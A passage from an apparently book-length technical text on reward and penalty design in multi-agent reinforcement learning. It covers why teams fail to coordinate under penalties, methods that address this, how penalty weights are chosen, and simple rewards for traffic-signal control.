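This calculation treats holding back as worth zero. Under a team reward, a hunter that holds back also loses $w$ whenever its teammate tries alone, so an attempt is the better choice if

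$$10q-w(1-q)>-wq,\qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad q>\frac{w}{10+2w}.$$

For a penalty of 2, the threshold is then 1/7 instead of 1/6. In *UneVEn*, Gupta, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) derive this condition for any reward and penalty, ignoring what happens in later steps.

| Penalty for a lone attempt | Threshold if holding back costs nothing | Threshold under a team reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.8% | 4.5% |
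| 1 | 9.1% | 8.3% |
| 2 | 16.7% | 14.3% |
| 5 | 33.3% | 25.0% |
| 10 | 50.0% | 33.3% |

An early preference against catching reinforces itself. Once both hunters prefer other actions, they try to catch prey only when they explore. Gupta and colleagues reduce the share of random actions from 100 to 5 per cent during training. At 5 per cent, a teammate that otherwise avoids catching joins in with a probability of 0.05/6, or about 0.8 per cent. An attempt then loses points on average, even with a penalty of only 0.1. Never trying is a Nash equilibrium for the two hunters, because a hunter that changes its policy alone can only lose points.

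### Eight hunters and eight prey

Böhmer, Kurin and Whiteson (2020), in *Deep Coordination Graphs*, tested this effect with eight hunters and eight prey on a 10×10 grid. Each hunter sees only the 5×5 area around it. A successful catch earns 10 points and removes the prey and both hunters, so a team can make at most four catches, for a total of 40 points. An episode lasts at most 200 steps.

Without a penalty, VDN, which adds up the agents' individual values, did as well as the best method. As the penalty grew, VDN's results across eight runs became less reliable, and at penalties of 1.5 or more it failed completely. At a penalty of 2, QMIX, VDN and IQL all ended with a return of 0.

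VDN failed at a lower penalty than the simple calculation predicts. Under a team reward, with a teammate that catches one time in six, an attempt should be worthwhile for penalties up to 2.5. But a hunter can catch only when it is next to prey, and an unlucky run of early failures can start the decline described above. Gupta and colleagues add that the estimated value of later steps shifts the threshold.

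Their own version of the task is harder because at least three of the eight hunters have to attempt a catch at the same time. Each of the three prey is worth 1 point. Two teammates acting at random have a 1/36 chance of both joining an attempt, so if holding back carries no penalty, an attempt should break even at a penalty of about 0.029. VDN still learned the task at a penalty of 0.004 but failed at 0.008, which is less than a hundredth of the reward for a catch. Without a penalty, every method they tested solved the task.

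The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a widely used benchmark in which a team of units fights another in a computer game, hides this problem because its default reward doesn't penalise the team for losing its own units. The benchmark's designers left this penalty out with QMIX in mind, according to Gupta and colleagues. When Gupta and colleagues weighted the team's own losses half as much as the enemy's, VDN and QMIX still won. With equal weights, both failed on many maps, including one that the benchmark classes as easy. Good results under the default reward are therefore weak evidence of how well an algorithm copes with a safety penalty.

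### Why the value of a joint catch gets lost

VDN cannot represent the hunters' rewards. Let $f_i$ be hunter $i$'s value for catching and $g_i$ its value for holding back. The sums would have to satisfy

$$f_1+f_2=10,\quad g_1+g_2=0,\quad f_1+g_2=-2,\quad g_1+f_2=-2 .$$

Adding the first two equations shows that the four values must sum to 10, but adding the last two shows that they must sum to −4, so no values satisfy all the equations. VDN therefore learns an approximation that depends on how often each combination occurs in training.

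In QMIX, raising one agent's value can never lower the team's value, so each agent's ranking of its own actions must be the same whatever the others do. A hunter's ranking changes with its teammate's action, because catching is the better choice only if the teammate also catches. Both algorithms can still represent the policy "always catch" by giving catching the highest value, but training may not arrive at those values.

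*Potentially Optimal Joint Actions Recognition for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) shows a penalty discouraging cooperation in a game where two agents each choose A, B or C. The team earns 8 if both choose A, loses 12 if only one does, earns 7.9 if both choose C, and otherwise earns nothing. The agents chose at random, so every pair of actions occurred equally often. QMIX estimated the value of both choosing A at −8.1 instead of 8, and settled on C.

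The estimates QMIX learned have a total squared error of 320, compared with 437 for the best estimates that rank A first. Squared error is the quantity QMIX is trained to minimize. Ranking A first adds error because it requires the estimate for "A and C" to be at least as high as the estimate for "C and C", although their true values are almost 20 points apart.

*Weighted QMIX* (Rashid, Farquhar and colleagues, 2020) uses a simpler version of the game, in which the agents also earn nothing when both choose C. That version doesn't show the failure. The paper's fit assigns −12 to every pair containing an A, for an error of 400. But assigning 8 to "both A" and −6 to every other pair satisfies the same restriction, lowers the error to 288, and ranks the right pair first.

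The restriction is only one cause. Rashid and colleagues report that QPLEX, which can represent any joint values, failed in the eight-hunter task at a penalty of 2, as did MADDPG and MASAC, two methods with central critics. An algorithm that can represent the value of a joint catch still needs enough joint catches during training to learn that value.

### Remedies and where they fail

A coordination graph, the remedy of Böhmer and colleagues, gives pairs of agents a value of their own. Each agent is a point in the graph, each line between two agents stands for a pair, and the team's value is

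$$Q(\mathbf a)=\sum_i f_i(a_i)+\sum_{\{i,j\}} f_{ij}(a_i,a_j),$$

leaving out constants that average the two sums. The pair term can give "both catch" a high value and a lone attempt a low one. Eight agents with six actions each have 1.7 million joint actions, but only 28 pairs with 36 combinations each. All pairs share one neural network, so what one pair experiences also trains the others.

When every pair of hunters was connected, all runs solved the task at a penalty of 2. When the connections formed only a ring, a line or a star, some runs succeeded and others failed completely. Böhmer and colleagues suggest that in the failed runs, the early lucky catches involved hunters that weren't connected. The method also needs communication during execution, because the agents find the best joint action by passing messages along the graph, so it doesn't produce a product policy.

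Li, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Implicit Coordination Graphs for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, let a network learn how strongly to connect each pair of agents in a coordination graph. In one variant, only the central critic uses the graph, so the agents can act separately after training. They report that their method overcomes relative overgeneralisation in a predator-prey task.

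Weighted QMIX keeps QMIX's restriction but changes how much each error counts. In the game with A, B and C, suppose that errors on all pairs except "both A" count a tenth as much. The estimates that rank A first then have an error of 44, compared with 266 for the ones QMIX learned. The right joint action to give full weight isn't known in advance, so the algorithm trains a second, unrestricted network to help identify it. That network also needs successful catches in its training data.

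Both versions of weighted QMIX solved the eight-hunter task at a penalty of 2. But Gupta and colleagues found that weighted QMIX, like VDN, failed in their three-catcher task at penalties of 0.008 or more. Weighted QMIX also did worse than ordinary QMIX on the StarCraft map "corridor". Rashid and colleagues attribute this partly to the design of the second network.

Another approach lets the team learn to cooperate before it faces the full penalty. In *CURO* (Shi, Liu and Peng, 2022), the team first trains with a smaller penalty. In the predator-prey and StarCraft tests, this starting penalty is zero. Training then continues with the full penalty, starting from the learned network and the stored experience. If the team still fails, the next attempt starts with a penalty closer to the full one.

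Shi and colleagues tested this with 16 hunters, 16 prey, three hunters needed per catch and a penalty of 2. QMIX, QPLEX and weighted QMIX learned nothing useful, while QMIX with the easier first stage solved the task. Keeping the stored experience helped the team retain what it had learned, because that experience includes successful catches, whereas new experience under the full penalty may at first be mostly failures. In the factory, by contrast, experience recorded before a new penalty might have misled the agents.

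Shi and colleagues also found the problem in policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policies directly. They trained several agents to control parts of one simulated robot and penalised backward movement heavily. Adding an easier first stage of training improved HATRPO in all four tasks and HAPPO in most of them. Their method requires an explicit penalty for failed coordination, which the designer must be able to reduce. The first stage also lets agents break the rule without penalty, so it should be run in a simulator.

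UneVEn, the method of Gupta and colleagues, trains on many penalties at once. Its networks predict how often each rewarded or penalised event will happen, and multiply these predictions by the weights of any version of the reward. During exploration, the agents often act on versions they have already solved, which produces more joint catches from which they can learn the harder versions. The method solved the three-catcher task at all four penalties tested, up to 0.016, but it assumes the designer knows the events and their weights.

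Huang and colleagues designed POW to improve on weighted QMIX's choice of weights. An extra network identifies the joint actions that might be best, and the main network trains only on those. The table gives average returns, out of a maximum of 40, over five runs with larger penalties.

| Method | Penalty 4 | Penalty 5 |
|---|---|---|
| QMIX, VDN and QPLEX | 0 | 0 |
| Weighted QMIX, optimistic version | 8 | 0 |
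| Weighted QMIX, central version | 16 | 8 |
| ResQ | 40 | 0 |
| QMIX with POW | 40 | 40 |

An average of 16 probably means that two of the five runs succeeded and the rest earned nothing, and an average of 8 that only one succeeded. Teams can therefore now learn under penalties where they failed in 2020, although the older algorithms still fail when used unchanged. POW adds 15 to 20 per cent to training time. Huang and colleagues tested it only with discrete actions and report no results for a task that needs three hunters per catch.

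### Charging one agent for a failed attempt

Penalising only the hunter that tries alone makes cooperation harder to learn than penalising the whole team. Holding back then carries no penalty, so when the penalty is 2, a hunter's teammate must join in more than 1/6 of the time, rather than 1/7, for trying to be worthwhile. The difference grows with the penalty. Under a team reward, no penalty can deter a hunter whose teammate joins in more than half of the time, because holding back would incur the penalty more often than trying. If only the lone hunter is penalised, a large enough penalty always deters it. With a teammate that joins in 90 per cent of the time, any penalty above 90 is enough.

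It is also unclear which hunter is responsible. The score would have been 0 instead of −2 if the hunter that attacked alone had held back, and 10 if the other hunter had joined it. Penalizing only the hunter that held back would make catching the better choice at any $q$ above zero. But a hunter could then attack alone without being penalized, which is what the penalty is meant to prevent.

COMA, a method with a central critic, compares each agent's action with the average over that agent's possible actions, holding the others' actions fixed. Suppose that both hunters choose among six actions at random, and one tries to hunt alone. That attempt scores −2 against an average of −0.33, so the hunter's credit is −1.67. The other hunter's choice to hold back also scores −2, but its average is 0 because joining in would have earned 10, so its credit is −2. The method therefore discourages both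 hunting alone and holding back.

COMA still leaves the threshold at 1/7, because the average it subtracts does not depend on the action the agent chose and so cannot change which action does better over many steps. Subtracting the average can make learning less noisy. Li and colleagues consider COMA useful for assigning credit under shared rewards, but point out that it doesn't model which agents need to coordinate.

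Distant hunters also lose points when others fail, as robot C does at its charging point. Penalizing only the hunters next to the prey, including those that held back, would remove this noise and leave the threshold at 1/7. The predator-prey experiments described here all used a team reward, so they don't test this change.

### A learning failure or a high price

A team that avoids a job may also be responding correctly to the reward, as robot A does when the collision penalty exceeds the break-even point for the shortcut. The two hunters, however, earn 10 points and incur no penalty if they catch together. This is their best option however large the penalty is, so if they stop trying, they have failed to learn it.

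This may change with what the hunters can observe. Suppose that fog hides them from each other and that, under the best policy available to them, they catch together in only 10 per cent of attempts, while one hunter tries alone in the other 90 per cent. An attempt then loses an average of 0.8 points, so with a penalty of 2 the hunters should stay away. The designer would have to improve the hunters' sensors or reconsider the penalty.

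The designer can tell the two cases apart by training a second team without the penalty and then measuring its return with the full penalty included. If this team scores higher than the one that avoids the job, the first team's training failed. In the eight-hunter task with a penalty of 5, the team trained with POW earned 40 points and the QMIX team earned 0 under the same reward, so QMIX's result was a learning failure. A lower score is less informative, because the second team may never have learned to avoid lone attempts and might still learn to with further training under the penalty.

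The distinction matters because lowering the penalty can appear to fix both problems. If learning has failed, better training could fix the problem without permanently reducing the protection that the penalty provides.

### No violations and no catches

A return of 0 in the eight-hunter task almost certainly means that the hunters never tried to catch anything, since every lone attempt would have reduced the return. These teams would therefore comply fully with a safety rule against attacking alone.

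Comparing teams only by their violations can rank a useful team below one that never moves. Gupta and colleagues trained UneVEn at a penalty of 0.004 and tested the resulting policies at penalties from 0.2 to 1. Assuming the team caught all three prey, they estimated that it made between 1.2 and 1.75 failed capture attempts per episode, whereas a team that never moved would make none.

The number of violations also depends on how often a team takes the risk. A team that violates the rule in 5 of 100 attempts has more violations than one that does so in 1 of 2, but its violation rate is one-tenth as high. A safety report therefore needs to include the numbers of attempts and completed jobs as well as violations.

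Overcaution can also be partial. Huang and colleagues tested their methods on simulated cars at a road junction. They describe the policies from centrally weighted QMIX as overly conservative. Those policies had a success rate of 43 per cent, compared with 92 per cent for QMIX with POW.

Once a team has learned the task, the penalty can work as intended. Shi and colleagues used their method to train StarCraft teams under the full penalty for lost units. These teams lost fewer units or took less damage than ordinary QMIX teams trained without the penalty, and still won nearly every battle.

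## How the weights are chosen

A penalty that is too small lets agents break the rule, and one that is too large can stop them from doing the job. Most designers look for a weight in between by trial and error. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* reports on eight research groups that shared how they set the rewards for their self-driving cars. All eight adjusted the weights or the terms by hand until the car drove well enough. For some tasks, a designer can calculate suitable weights in advance.

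### Calculating weights from bounds

Some rules matter so much more than others that no number of minor violations should outweigh a major one. Leahy, Mann and Serlin (2023), in *Safety-Aware Task Composition for Discrete and Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, turn such a ranking into penalties for a single agent. Each penalty is a constant $C_p$ times the one below it.

Suppose a robot loses 0.1 points per step. It should avoid storage areas if it can, but avoiding areas where people work matters most. The route with the fewest violations takes at most 19 steps on every trip, so the designer sets $C_p$ to 20.

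| Type of step | Points lost | Equivalent to |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.1 | – |
| Through a storage area | 2 | 20 ordinary steps |
| Through an area where people work | 40 | 20 storage steps |

An agent that makes a 19-step trip entirely through storage areas loses 38 points, which is less than the penalty for one step among people. If all 19 steps are ordinary, it loses 1.9 points, which is less than the penalty for one step through storage.

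Leahy and colleagues interpret $C_p$ as the length of the detour that the agent may take to avoid a forbidden region. Here, the robot accepts up to 20 extra steps to avoid one step in a storage area. If the route around storage were 30 steps longer, the robot would lose 3 points for the extra steps but only 2 for crossing storage, so it would cross. The designer therefore needs to know how long the detours can get. If the map is unknown, Leahy and colleagues suggest estimating $C_p$ from experience, choosing it by rule of thumb, or making it very large.

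The robot must also lose points for stopping in the wrong place, or it could avoid the other penalties by stopping early. In this example, it loses 40 or 800 points, depending on where it stops. The penalties now range from 0.1 to 800. Leahy and colleagues found that their penalties made training harder, partly because returns start out very negative. They added the penalties only after the agent could reach its goals, much like the gradual scheme in the factory. A smaller $C_p$ than the proof requires often worked too, and sped up learning.

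The proof assumes that the outcome of every action is certain. Suppose instead that a shortcut carries a 1 per cent risk of taking one step among people. The average loss is 0.4 points, so the robot takes the shortcut if it saves five steps. Leahy and colleagues say that the assumption is easy to relax in practice, but under uncertainty the robot can again trade penalties against other gains, so the strict ranking no longer holds.

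Ni, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning based Constrained Optimal Control*, calculate weights for a team with a shared reward. In their test, three simulated agents must cover three landmarks within 25 steps, without coming too close to each other and with as few moves as possible. The team earns $\alpha$ for covering the landmarks, loses $\lambda$ for a collision and loses $m$ per move. (The paper writes the last weight as a negative number, $\mu=-m$.) An episode ends when the team finishes, collides or runs out of time. Without discounting, the conditions are

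$$\lambda>\alpha,\qquad m<\frac{\alpha}{\tau},$$

where $\tau$ is the largest number of moves that a team obeying all the rules may need.

Under these conditions, a team that finishes safely within $\tau$ moves gets a score above $\alpha-(\alpha/\tau)\,\tau=0$. A team that collides scores at most $\alpha-\lambda$, which is negative, even if it covers the landmarks in the same step. A team that runs out of time scores zero or less. Finishing safely is therefore always best, and the safe team that finishes in the fewest moves scores highest. The argument depends on ending the episode at the first collision, because otherwise a team could collide early and still collect other rewards.

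Ni and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 10, $\lambda$ to 10.5 and $m$ to 0.12, then tried weights ten times too small or too large, with three random seeds.

| Changed weight | Does it meet the conditions? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Collision penalty 1.05 | No | More collisions |
| Collision penalty 105 | Yes | Few collisions, but more moves |
| Move cost 1.2 | No | More failures to cover the landmarks |
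| Move cost 0.012 | Yes | No reduction in moves |

The two weights that meet the conditions leave the best joint policy unchanged, so their poor results come from training. Ni and colleagues therefore recommend weights close to the bounds. They did not test smaller errors, such as a penalty twice as large as necessary.

To estimate $\tau$, they first trained the team on two easier problems, covering the landmarks as fast as possible without the collision rule and then with it. This took 70 million of the 110 million training steps, though it also gave the team a good starting policy. Counting moves would have been enough for the estimate alone. Three agents can make at most 75 moves in 25 steps, so any penalty per move below 10/75, or about 0.133, meets the condition.

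The easier problems used discounting and a small guidance reward, with weight $\beta$, for approaching the landmarks. The paper requires

$$\beta<\frac{\alpha\,\gamma^{25}(1-\gamma)^2}{2\rho\,(1-\gamma^{25})},$$

where $\rho$ is an upper limit on the size of the guidance term. At $\gamma=0.99$, and with a guidance term that can exceed 1, the right-hand side is below 0.002. Ni and colleagues used 0.035, so their guarantee, as printed, does not cover these stages. The theory also assumes a system without noise, and they leave random disturbances to later work.

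### Searching by hand or at random

Where no formula applies, the designer has to train agents under different weights and compare the results. Ni and colleagues object that this takes engineers a lot of effort and leaves them unable to explain why a particular weighting works. They cite work by Serena Booth and others on the perils of trial and error.

The chosen weights may also suit only the algorithm they were tuned on. In the factory, the same penalties affected DQN and VDN agents differently, so a designer who tuned them on DQN would need to check them again before switching to VDN.

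Weights can also fit the training conditions too closely. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues point out in *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) that designers check a reward against the scenarios they have in mind, while agents later encounter others, such as new types of terrain. Their single-agent method treats the designed reward as evidence of what the designer wanted in the original scenarios. It infers which objectives could have led the designer to choose that reward and plans cautiously in new conditions.

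Choosing penalty weights by random search gave poor results in a single-agent driving experiment. In *Deep Constrained Q-learning*, Kalweit, Huegle and colleagues (2020) trained a simulated car to change lanes on a motorway. The car received more reward the closer it stayed to its desired speed, and was penalised for changing lanes and for driving in lanes further to the left. They sampled 50 combinations of penalty weights and trained a policy for each. The resulting cars either drove fast and committed many violations or drove slowly and committed few.

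The violations were breaches of a keep-right rule and a comfort limit on lane changes, not collisions. A safety check blocked dangerous lane changes in all cases.

Kalweit and colleagues' own method achieved a better combination of speed and compliance, with fast driving and no broken rules. It leaves forbidden actions out of the value estimates during training, so it needs no penalty weights. In a small example, one road leads to a fork with a forbidden exit worth 3 and a permitted exit worth 1, while another road leads to a permitted exit worth 2. An agent trained without the rule takes the first road to reach the exit worth 3, but a filter added after training blocks that exit and leaves the agent with 1. If the forbidden exit is excluded during training, the agent learns that the first road is worth only 1 and takes the second.

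The search may have failed because the penalties did not match the rules. The keep-right rule required the car to move over only when both its own lane and the lane to its right had a gap of at least ten seconds ahead. Its penalty applied in every lane but the rightmost, even while the car was legally overtaking. The comfort limit allowed two lane changes in ten seconds, but its penalty applied to every lane change. A weight large enough to prevent violations would therefore also have discouraged permitted manoeuvres, and more samples would not have solved this.

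The number of combinations also grows quickly. With five values for each of three weights, a full grid needs 125 training runs, before any repeats with other random seeds. *GOV-REK* (Rana, Oesterle and Brinkmann, 2024) reduces the training needed to search for extra rewards in cooperative teams by stopping poor candidates early. For example, the designer could train 27 candidates for one unit each, keep the best nine and train them three times as long, and continue in the same way until one remains. Each of the four rounds uses 27 units, for a total of 108, while training all 27 candidates to the end would use 729.

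However, early stopping favours rewards that produce quick progress. In the factory, the full set of penalties slowed the agents down at first, so a search that ranked candidates by early task performance might have rejected it. Rana and colleagues let the designer select on several objectives, which could include the number of violations. They also scale the extra rewards to a fixed total to preserve the best policies, but scaling alone does not make a reward potential-based.

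### When a sweep finds no good setting

*Tuning Safety Penalties in Reinforcement Learning*, published by Weights & Biases, a company that makes experiment-tracking software, shows three ways a search over a single penalty can give disappointing results. The experiments used SafeLife, a single-agent benchmark in which moving patterns of cells fill a grid. The agent should complete a task while disturbing unrelated patterns as little as possible, so it loses points for side effects in proportion to a weight.

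In a task that required creating new patterns, agents achieved either a moderately high reward or few side effects, but never both. The overall score weighted side effects heavily, and every trained agent scored below zero, worse than an agent that does nothing would score.

In another task, the agent had to remove patterns. Changing the penalty weight had little effect below about 0.35. Above that, performance dropped quickly, but side effects fell to almost nothing only at still higher weights. At the weights in between, both performance and safety were poor. Training had failed to find the best policy at these weights. An agent trained with a smaller weight did more of the task and caused no more side effects, so it would also have scored higher under the larger weight.

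The last task was to reach an exit through two regions, one with fragile patterns and one with robust patterns that recover after a disturbance. Larger penalties reduced side effects, but the agents never reliably learned to take the route through the robust patterns. Weights & Biases concludes that finding the right balance is not always enough, and that some tasks need new training techniques.

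### Changing the penalty during training

A designer can also let the penalty vary. The multipliers described earlier do this automatically, rising while the team exceeds its budget. In 2025, Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey, in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, proposed "incrementally penalized" training, or IP3O. Despite its name, the penalty in IP3O follows the measured cost and has no timetable. If $x$ is the amount by which the average cost exceeds the budget, the penalty is $\eta$ times

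$$f(x)=\begin{cases}x & \text{if } x\ge 0,\\ \alpha\,(e^{x/\alpha}-1) & \text{if } x<0.\end{cases}$$

Below the budget, the penalty turns into a bonus that levels off at $\eta\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is a setting of the method and is unrelated to the reward in the landmark task. The curve has the same slope on both sides of the budget, so the training signal changes smoothly there. With P3O, which penalises only the excess, the signal starts abruptly at the budget.

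With IP3O's bonus, there may again be no weight that selects the best policy within the budget. In the corridor with a budget of 0.01 collisions, slow driving saves 0.4 points and uses the budget exactly, while fast driving saves 1 point and exceeds it by 0.01. With P3O's penalty, slow driving is best at any weight above 60. With IP3O and $\alpha=0.5$, the long aisle earns a bonus of $0.0099\,\eta$, which beats slow driving if $\eta$ is above about 40. Slow driving beats fast driving only if $\eta$ is above 60, so no value of $\eta$ makes slow driving best. With $\alpha=0.001$, the bonus is at most $0.001\,\eta$, and slow driving is best for any $\eta$ between 60 and 400. The designer therefore has to choose $\alpha$ to match the scale of the cost.

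Hazra and colleagues state that IP3O has the same solution as the constrained problem if $\eta$ is at least as large as the largest optimal multiplier and the duality gap is zero. This seems too strong. If $\eta$ is larger than the multiplier, an agent exactly at its budget can become slightly safer and gain more from the bonus than it loses in reward, so it will stay below the budget.

The single-agent tests of IP3O used an $\alpha$ of 0.1, 0.5 or 1, depending on the benchmark. At 0.1, agents earned more but often exceeded the budget. IP3O had the fewest violations overall in two of the three benchmarks and came close to the best method in the other. In a multi-agent test, a team of simulated cars trained with IP3O earned about as much as teams trained with two existing methods. The paper doesn't report how many violations occurred in that test, so it provides no evidence that IP3O makes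 teams safer.

A schedule changes the rule or its penalty during training. Ni and colleagues kept the collision penalty at 12.5 and tightened the rule. Their agents first trained without a minimum distance, then had to stay 0.25 units apart, and finally 0.3. This avoids the need for a very large penalty, but early in training the agents practise movements that the final rule forbids. The resulting team outperformed one trained with the simulator's original reward. The two setups also differed in their reward terms and conditions for ending an episode, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the schedule.

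### Rewards written by language models

A language model can write the reward as a short computer program. Urgun and Gungor tested this with two agents in *Overcooked*, a simulated kitchen in which the team earns 20 points for each soup it delivers. The model received a description of the task and the events the simulator can measure, and wrote four programs that gave each agent extra rewards. Automatic checks rejected programs that did not run or gave inconsistent results, and limited the size of the rewards.

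For each remaining program, Urgun and Gungor trained a new team and measured its return from soups alone. They then gave the model the candidates' results, along with measures of how evenly the extra rewards were split between the two agents and how closely the agents' actions depended on each other. The model used this information to write four more programs. The table compares the default reward, which is given only for soups, with the best program from each round.

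| Kitchen | Return: default | Round 1 | Round 2 | Invalid deliveries: default | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 148 | 180 | 188 | 1.15 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Forced Coordination | 32 | 55 | 103 | 0.80 | 1.25 | 0.30 |
| Coordination Ring | 13 | 102 | 153 | 11.30 | 3.50 | 0.85 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 231 | 322 | 381 | 6.15 | 3.45 | 1.55 |

The gains are large, especially in the two kitchens where agents must hand over items or avoid blocking each other. But the default reward gives no feedback before the first delivery, so almost any sensible intermediate reward might have helped. Urgun and Gungor did not compare the programs with rewards written by people or with a random search of the same size.

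None of the programs had to enforce a safety rule. The selection method picks the program with the highest task return, so it would reject a program that prevents violations in favor of one that delivers slightly more. Similarly, in the Cramped Room, the second-round program earned 8 points more than the first-round one but had 0.5 more invalid deliveries per episode. With a penalty of more than 16 points per invalid delivery, the first-round program would have been the better choice. A designer could avoid this by setting a limit on violations and comparing returns only among the programs that meet it.

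Language models can also turn a written rule into a cost that is kept separate from the reward. Wang, Fang and colleagues presented one such method, SMALL, in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints* (2026). One language model shortens a rule such as "avoid the blue hazard zone" to a clear sentence. A second, smaller one uses a description of what each agent observes to determine whether the agent is breaking the rule. If it is, a text-encoding network measures how similar the rule and the description are in meaning, and the cost depends on that similarity. The user sets a budget for the cost, and a multiplier weighs the predicted costs against the team reward.

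The user no longer has to write a cost function, but the budget becomes harder to interpret. If one violation has a cost of 0.6 because its description closely matches the rule, and another has a cost of 0.3, a budget of 3 allows five of the first kind or ten of the second. Rewording the rule could change these numbers. If the cost used only the yes-or-no decision, it would again be a count of detected violations. Wang and colleagues report that SMALL leads to far fewer violations than standard algorithms at similar task performance, and state that it gives no formal guarantee.

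### One policy for many weights

The designer can also train one policy for a range of weights, then try different settings after training without having to train again. At the start of each episode, the trainer draws the weights at random and gives them to the agents as an extra input. Gupta and colleagues' method for the hunters, which learned under many penalties at once, used a similar idea to make learning easier, as did the policies that take a multiplier as an input.

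The method reduces the computation needed to search through the weights, but it can only produce behaviour that a fixed weight could also produce, so robot A would still never drive slowly in the corridor.

When the weights are an input to the policy, all members of a cooperative team should receive the same ones. If one agent acts on a collision penalty of 40 and another on a penalty of 60, they pursue different goals, and each has to predict the other's behavior without knowing its weights. Training has to cover the range of weights evenly enough for the policy to work at every setting, and settings outside that range are untested. An operator can also weaken a safety rule in a working system by changing one number, so the company needs to control who may change the weights.

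### Time steps, team size and discounting

A weight can only be interpreted together with the units of its term. In the corridor, the break-even penalty was 50 for a shortcut that saved 10 steps. If an engineer halves the length of a time step so that the robots can react faster, the same shortcut saves 20 steps, worth 2 points. The break-even penalty rises to 100, and a penalty of 60 no longer deters the robot. To keep the break-even penalty at 50, the engineer would also have to halve the step cost.

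Published work often leaves out this information. Of the ten driving papers that *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* examined, only one fully described its reward, discount factor, time step and conditions for ending an episode.

Minor violations add up across agents, so ranked penalties have to account for team size. With five robots in the example above, the team can take 95 steps through storage areas and lose 190 points, more than the 40 it loses for one step among people. To keep the ranking strict, the designer would need a multiplier of 96 instead of 20, and the team would then lose 922 points for a step among people. The top penalty and its effect on the noise in training both grow roughly with the square of the number of robots.

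Discounting can also reverse the ranking of two violations. At the factory's discount factor of 0.95, a robot that takes 18 ordinary steps and then one step among people loses 17.1 points. A robot that takes twelve storage steps at the start of a trip loses 18.4 points, so training favors the worse violation because it comes later. In the SafeLife task of creating patterns, Weights & Biases chose a discount factor of 0.97 partly because exploring agents often destroyed their new patterns by accident, and with less discounting the later loss would have cancelled the reward for creating them.

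### Who decides how many violations are acceptable

Designers who tune a penalty weight may be deciding how many collisions are acceptable without stating the number. If they set a collision budget instead, they still have to choose that number, but it is explicit.

The people affected can judge outcomes more easily than weights. The designer could ask warehouse staff to compare a team that always takes the long aisle with one that saves 10 steps per trip and collides on 2 per cent of trips. If they prefer the long aisle, the penalty has to be above 50. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) introduces a metric for how well a reward function's ranking of outcomes agrees with a person's. According to the paper, the metric can mislead designers if the stated preferences do not reflect what the person believes. The metric uses one stakeholder's preferences, so the company has to decide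 whose preferences count if the delivery manager and the staff who walk through the corridor disagree.

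## What happens when reward terms are removed or added

Each term in a reward adds a weight to choose, so designers have a reason to leave terms out. But a term that looks unnecessary may be the only one that discourages some unwanted behaviour. Experiments that remove or add one term at a time can show which terms the agents need, provided they measure the agents' behaviour as well as the reward.

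### One measure for traffic signals

Traffic-signal control offers some of the best evidence for simple rewards. The goal is to reduce average travel time, but this also depends on things the signals don't control, such as how fast cars drive on an empty road. Researchers have therefore often rewarded weighted sums of other measures, including queue length, waiting time, delay and the number of signal changes. One earlier method combined at least five measures. In *Diagnosing Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control*, Zheng, Zang and colleagues (2019) found that different weightings of just waiting time and queue length led to very different travel times.

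Their own agent learns from queue length alone. It observes the number of cars in each approaching lane and which lights are green. At each step, it either keeps the current lights or moves on to the next setting in a fixed order. If $q_{t,j}$ cars are queueing in lane $j$, the reward is

$$R_t=-\sum_j q_{t,j}.$$

Each second that a car spends in a queue adds 1 to the queue length for that second and 1 second to the car's journey. Adding up the queues over time therefore gives the total time that all the cars spend waiting. If $N$ cars pass the junction in $\tau$ seconds, with an average of $\bar q$ cars queueing, the average travel time is

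$$\bar T=\frac{\tau\,\bar q}{N}+\frac{\ell}{\mu},$$

where $\ell$ is the length of the road and $\mu$ the speed of a car on an empty road. The signals can't change the second part, so the agent that minimises total queueing also minimises travel time. The derivation leaves out discounting and assumes that every car is either standing in a queue or driving at full speed.

Zheng and colleagues then varied only the reward, using one simulated junction with steady traffic. They chose the weights for the combined rewards by cross-validation.

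| Reward based on | Average travel time (s) |
|---|---|
| Queue length | 31.66 |
| Number of cars | 33.21 |
| Number of cars and queue length | 33.46 |
| Waiting time and queue length | 34.85 |
| Waiting time | 37.32 |
| Delay and queue length | 40.02 |
| Delay | 105.57 |

No added measure improved on queue length, but the theory doesn't explain the whole ranking. The number of cars on the approach, summed over time, equals the total time they spend there, so a reward based on it should do at least as well as queue length. It did 1.55 seconds worse, presumably because of training or chance, which could also account for part of the 3.19 seconds that the team lost by adding waiting time. The result for delay is even harder to explain, because in the derivation delay differs from travel time only by a constant. Either the experiment measured delay differently or the agent failed to learn from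 it.

The queue-length agent also beat a more elaborate method called IntelliLight in three simulated road networks. In the network with four junctions, the average travel time was 126.63 seconds with the queue-length agent and 375.21 seconds with IntelliLight. The two methods differed in their observations and neural networks as well as their rewards, so these tests can't show how much the simpler reward contributed.

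Zheng and colleagues also did not test a team reward. They controlled each junction individually, without explicit coordination. A junction that lets cars through quickly shortens its own queue but may lengthen the queue at the next junction.

### What later traffic work found

*Assessment of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning Traffic Signal Control* (Cabrejas Egea, Howell and colleagues, 2020) compared twelve rewards at a simulated junction in Greater Manchester, where a single agent controlled the lights. For each reward, the researchers trained ten agents, kept the best one and tested it in 100 simulated runs at each of three traffic levels. The table shows the average waiting time in seconds for four of the rewards and for a standard controller that doesn't learn.

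| Reward based on | Light traffic | Medium traffic | Heavy traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average speed, scaled by demand | 6.13 | 8.22 | 14.33 |
| Queue length | 6.59 | 8.97 | 16.21 |
| Time stopped | 6.64 | 11.88 | 26.27 |
| Cars that cleared the junction | 28.02 | 51.16 | 55.72 |
| No learning (standard controller) | 8.70 | 14.76 | 27.9 |

Queue length again did well, but average speed did better at every traffic level. The study supports using one well-chosen measure, though it didn't test sums of several measures.

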